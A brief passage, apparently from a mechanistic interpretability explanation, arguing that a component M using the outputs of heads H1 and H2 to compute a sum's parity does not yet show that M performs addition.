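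If $M$ combines the operands and the answer depends on that combination, we can say that on these prompts $M$ uses the outputs of $H_1$ and $H_2$ to compute whether the sum is even. We can't yet say that $M$ adds the numbers, because knowing that a sum is even doesn't tell us whether it is 32 or 34.
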